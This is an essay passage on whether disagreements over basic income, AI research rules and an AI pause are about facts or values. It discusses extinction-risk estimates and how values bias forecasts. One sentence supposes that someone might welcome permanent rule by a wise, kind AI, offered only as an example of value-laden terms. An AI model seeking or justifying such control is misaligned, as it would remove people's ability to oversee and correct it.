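Basic income differs from Friedman's example of the minimum wage because people don't agree on the aim. Even if everyone accepted the economists' forecast that a basic income would slightly reduce labour force participation, some would be glad that parents could spend more time with their children. Others would think it unfair to tax workers to support people who could work but choose not to.

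The dispute over research rules is more about facts. Yann LeCun opposes such rules largely because he thinks they would entrench big companies and that engineers can make AI safe without them. He might well accept containment standards if he came to believe that unregulated experiments would cause much worse break-ins. Someone who considers free inquiry a basic right would need a stronger reason to accept them.

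Whether to support a pause in AI development depends on both facts and values. If everyone agreed that a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 1% in a year, few people would oppose it, and hardly anyone would support it if they agreed it had no effect on safety. But if it would cut the risk from 3% to 2% and delay new medicines by ten years, people who agreed on those facts could reasonably support or oppose it.

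### When values shape beliefs

The objection to this approach is that facts and values can't be separated so neatly. Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the “Fact/Value Entanglement”*, discusses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's view that the two are entangled, with no sharp line between them. The term "existential catastrophe" is an example. Permanent rule by AI would count as one, but someone might welcome it if the AI was wise and kind. Their estimate of the probability of catastrophe would then differ from other people's partly because they disagree about what would be bad.

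Values can also influence beliefs about facts. Friedman admits that experts as well as laypeople are tempted to reject factual conclusions that seem to support policies they dislike. A person who hates regulation has a motive to believe AI is safe, while one who distrusts technology companies has a motive to believe it is dangerous. Two people might therefore never reach the agreement on facts that they have to imagine for the test.

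The test can still help people find out what they disagree about, as long as they don't assume that every stated probability is free of values. They can reduce the problem by describing outcomes in concrete terms, because "AI kills more than half of all people by 2100" leaves much less room for values to affect the estimate than "AI causes a catastrophe". Researchers could also ask people for a forecast before telling them which policy it would support, and then ask again afterwards. If the number changed, people's values probably influenced it.
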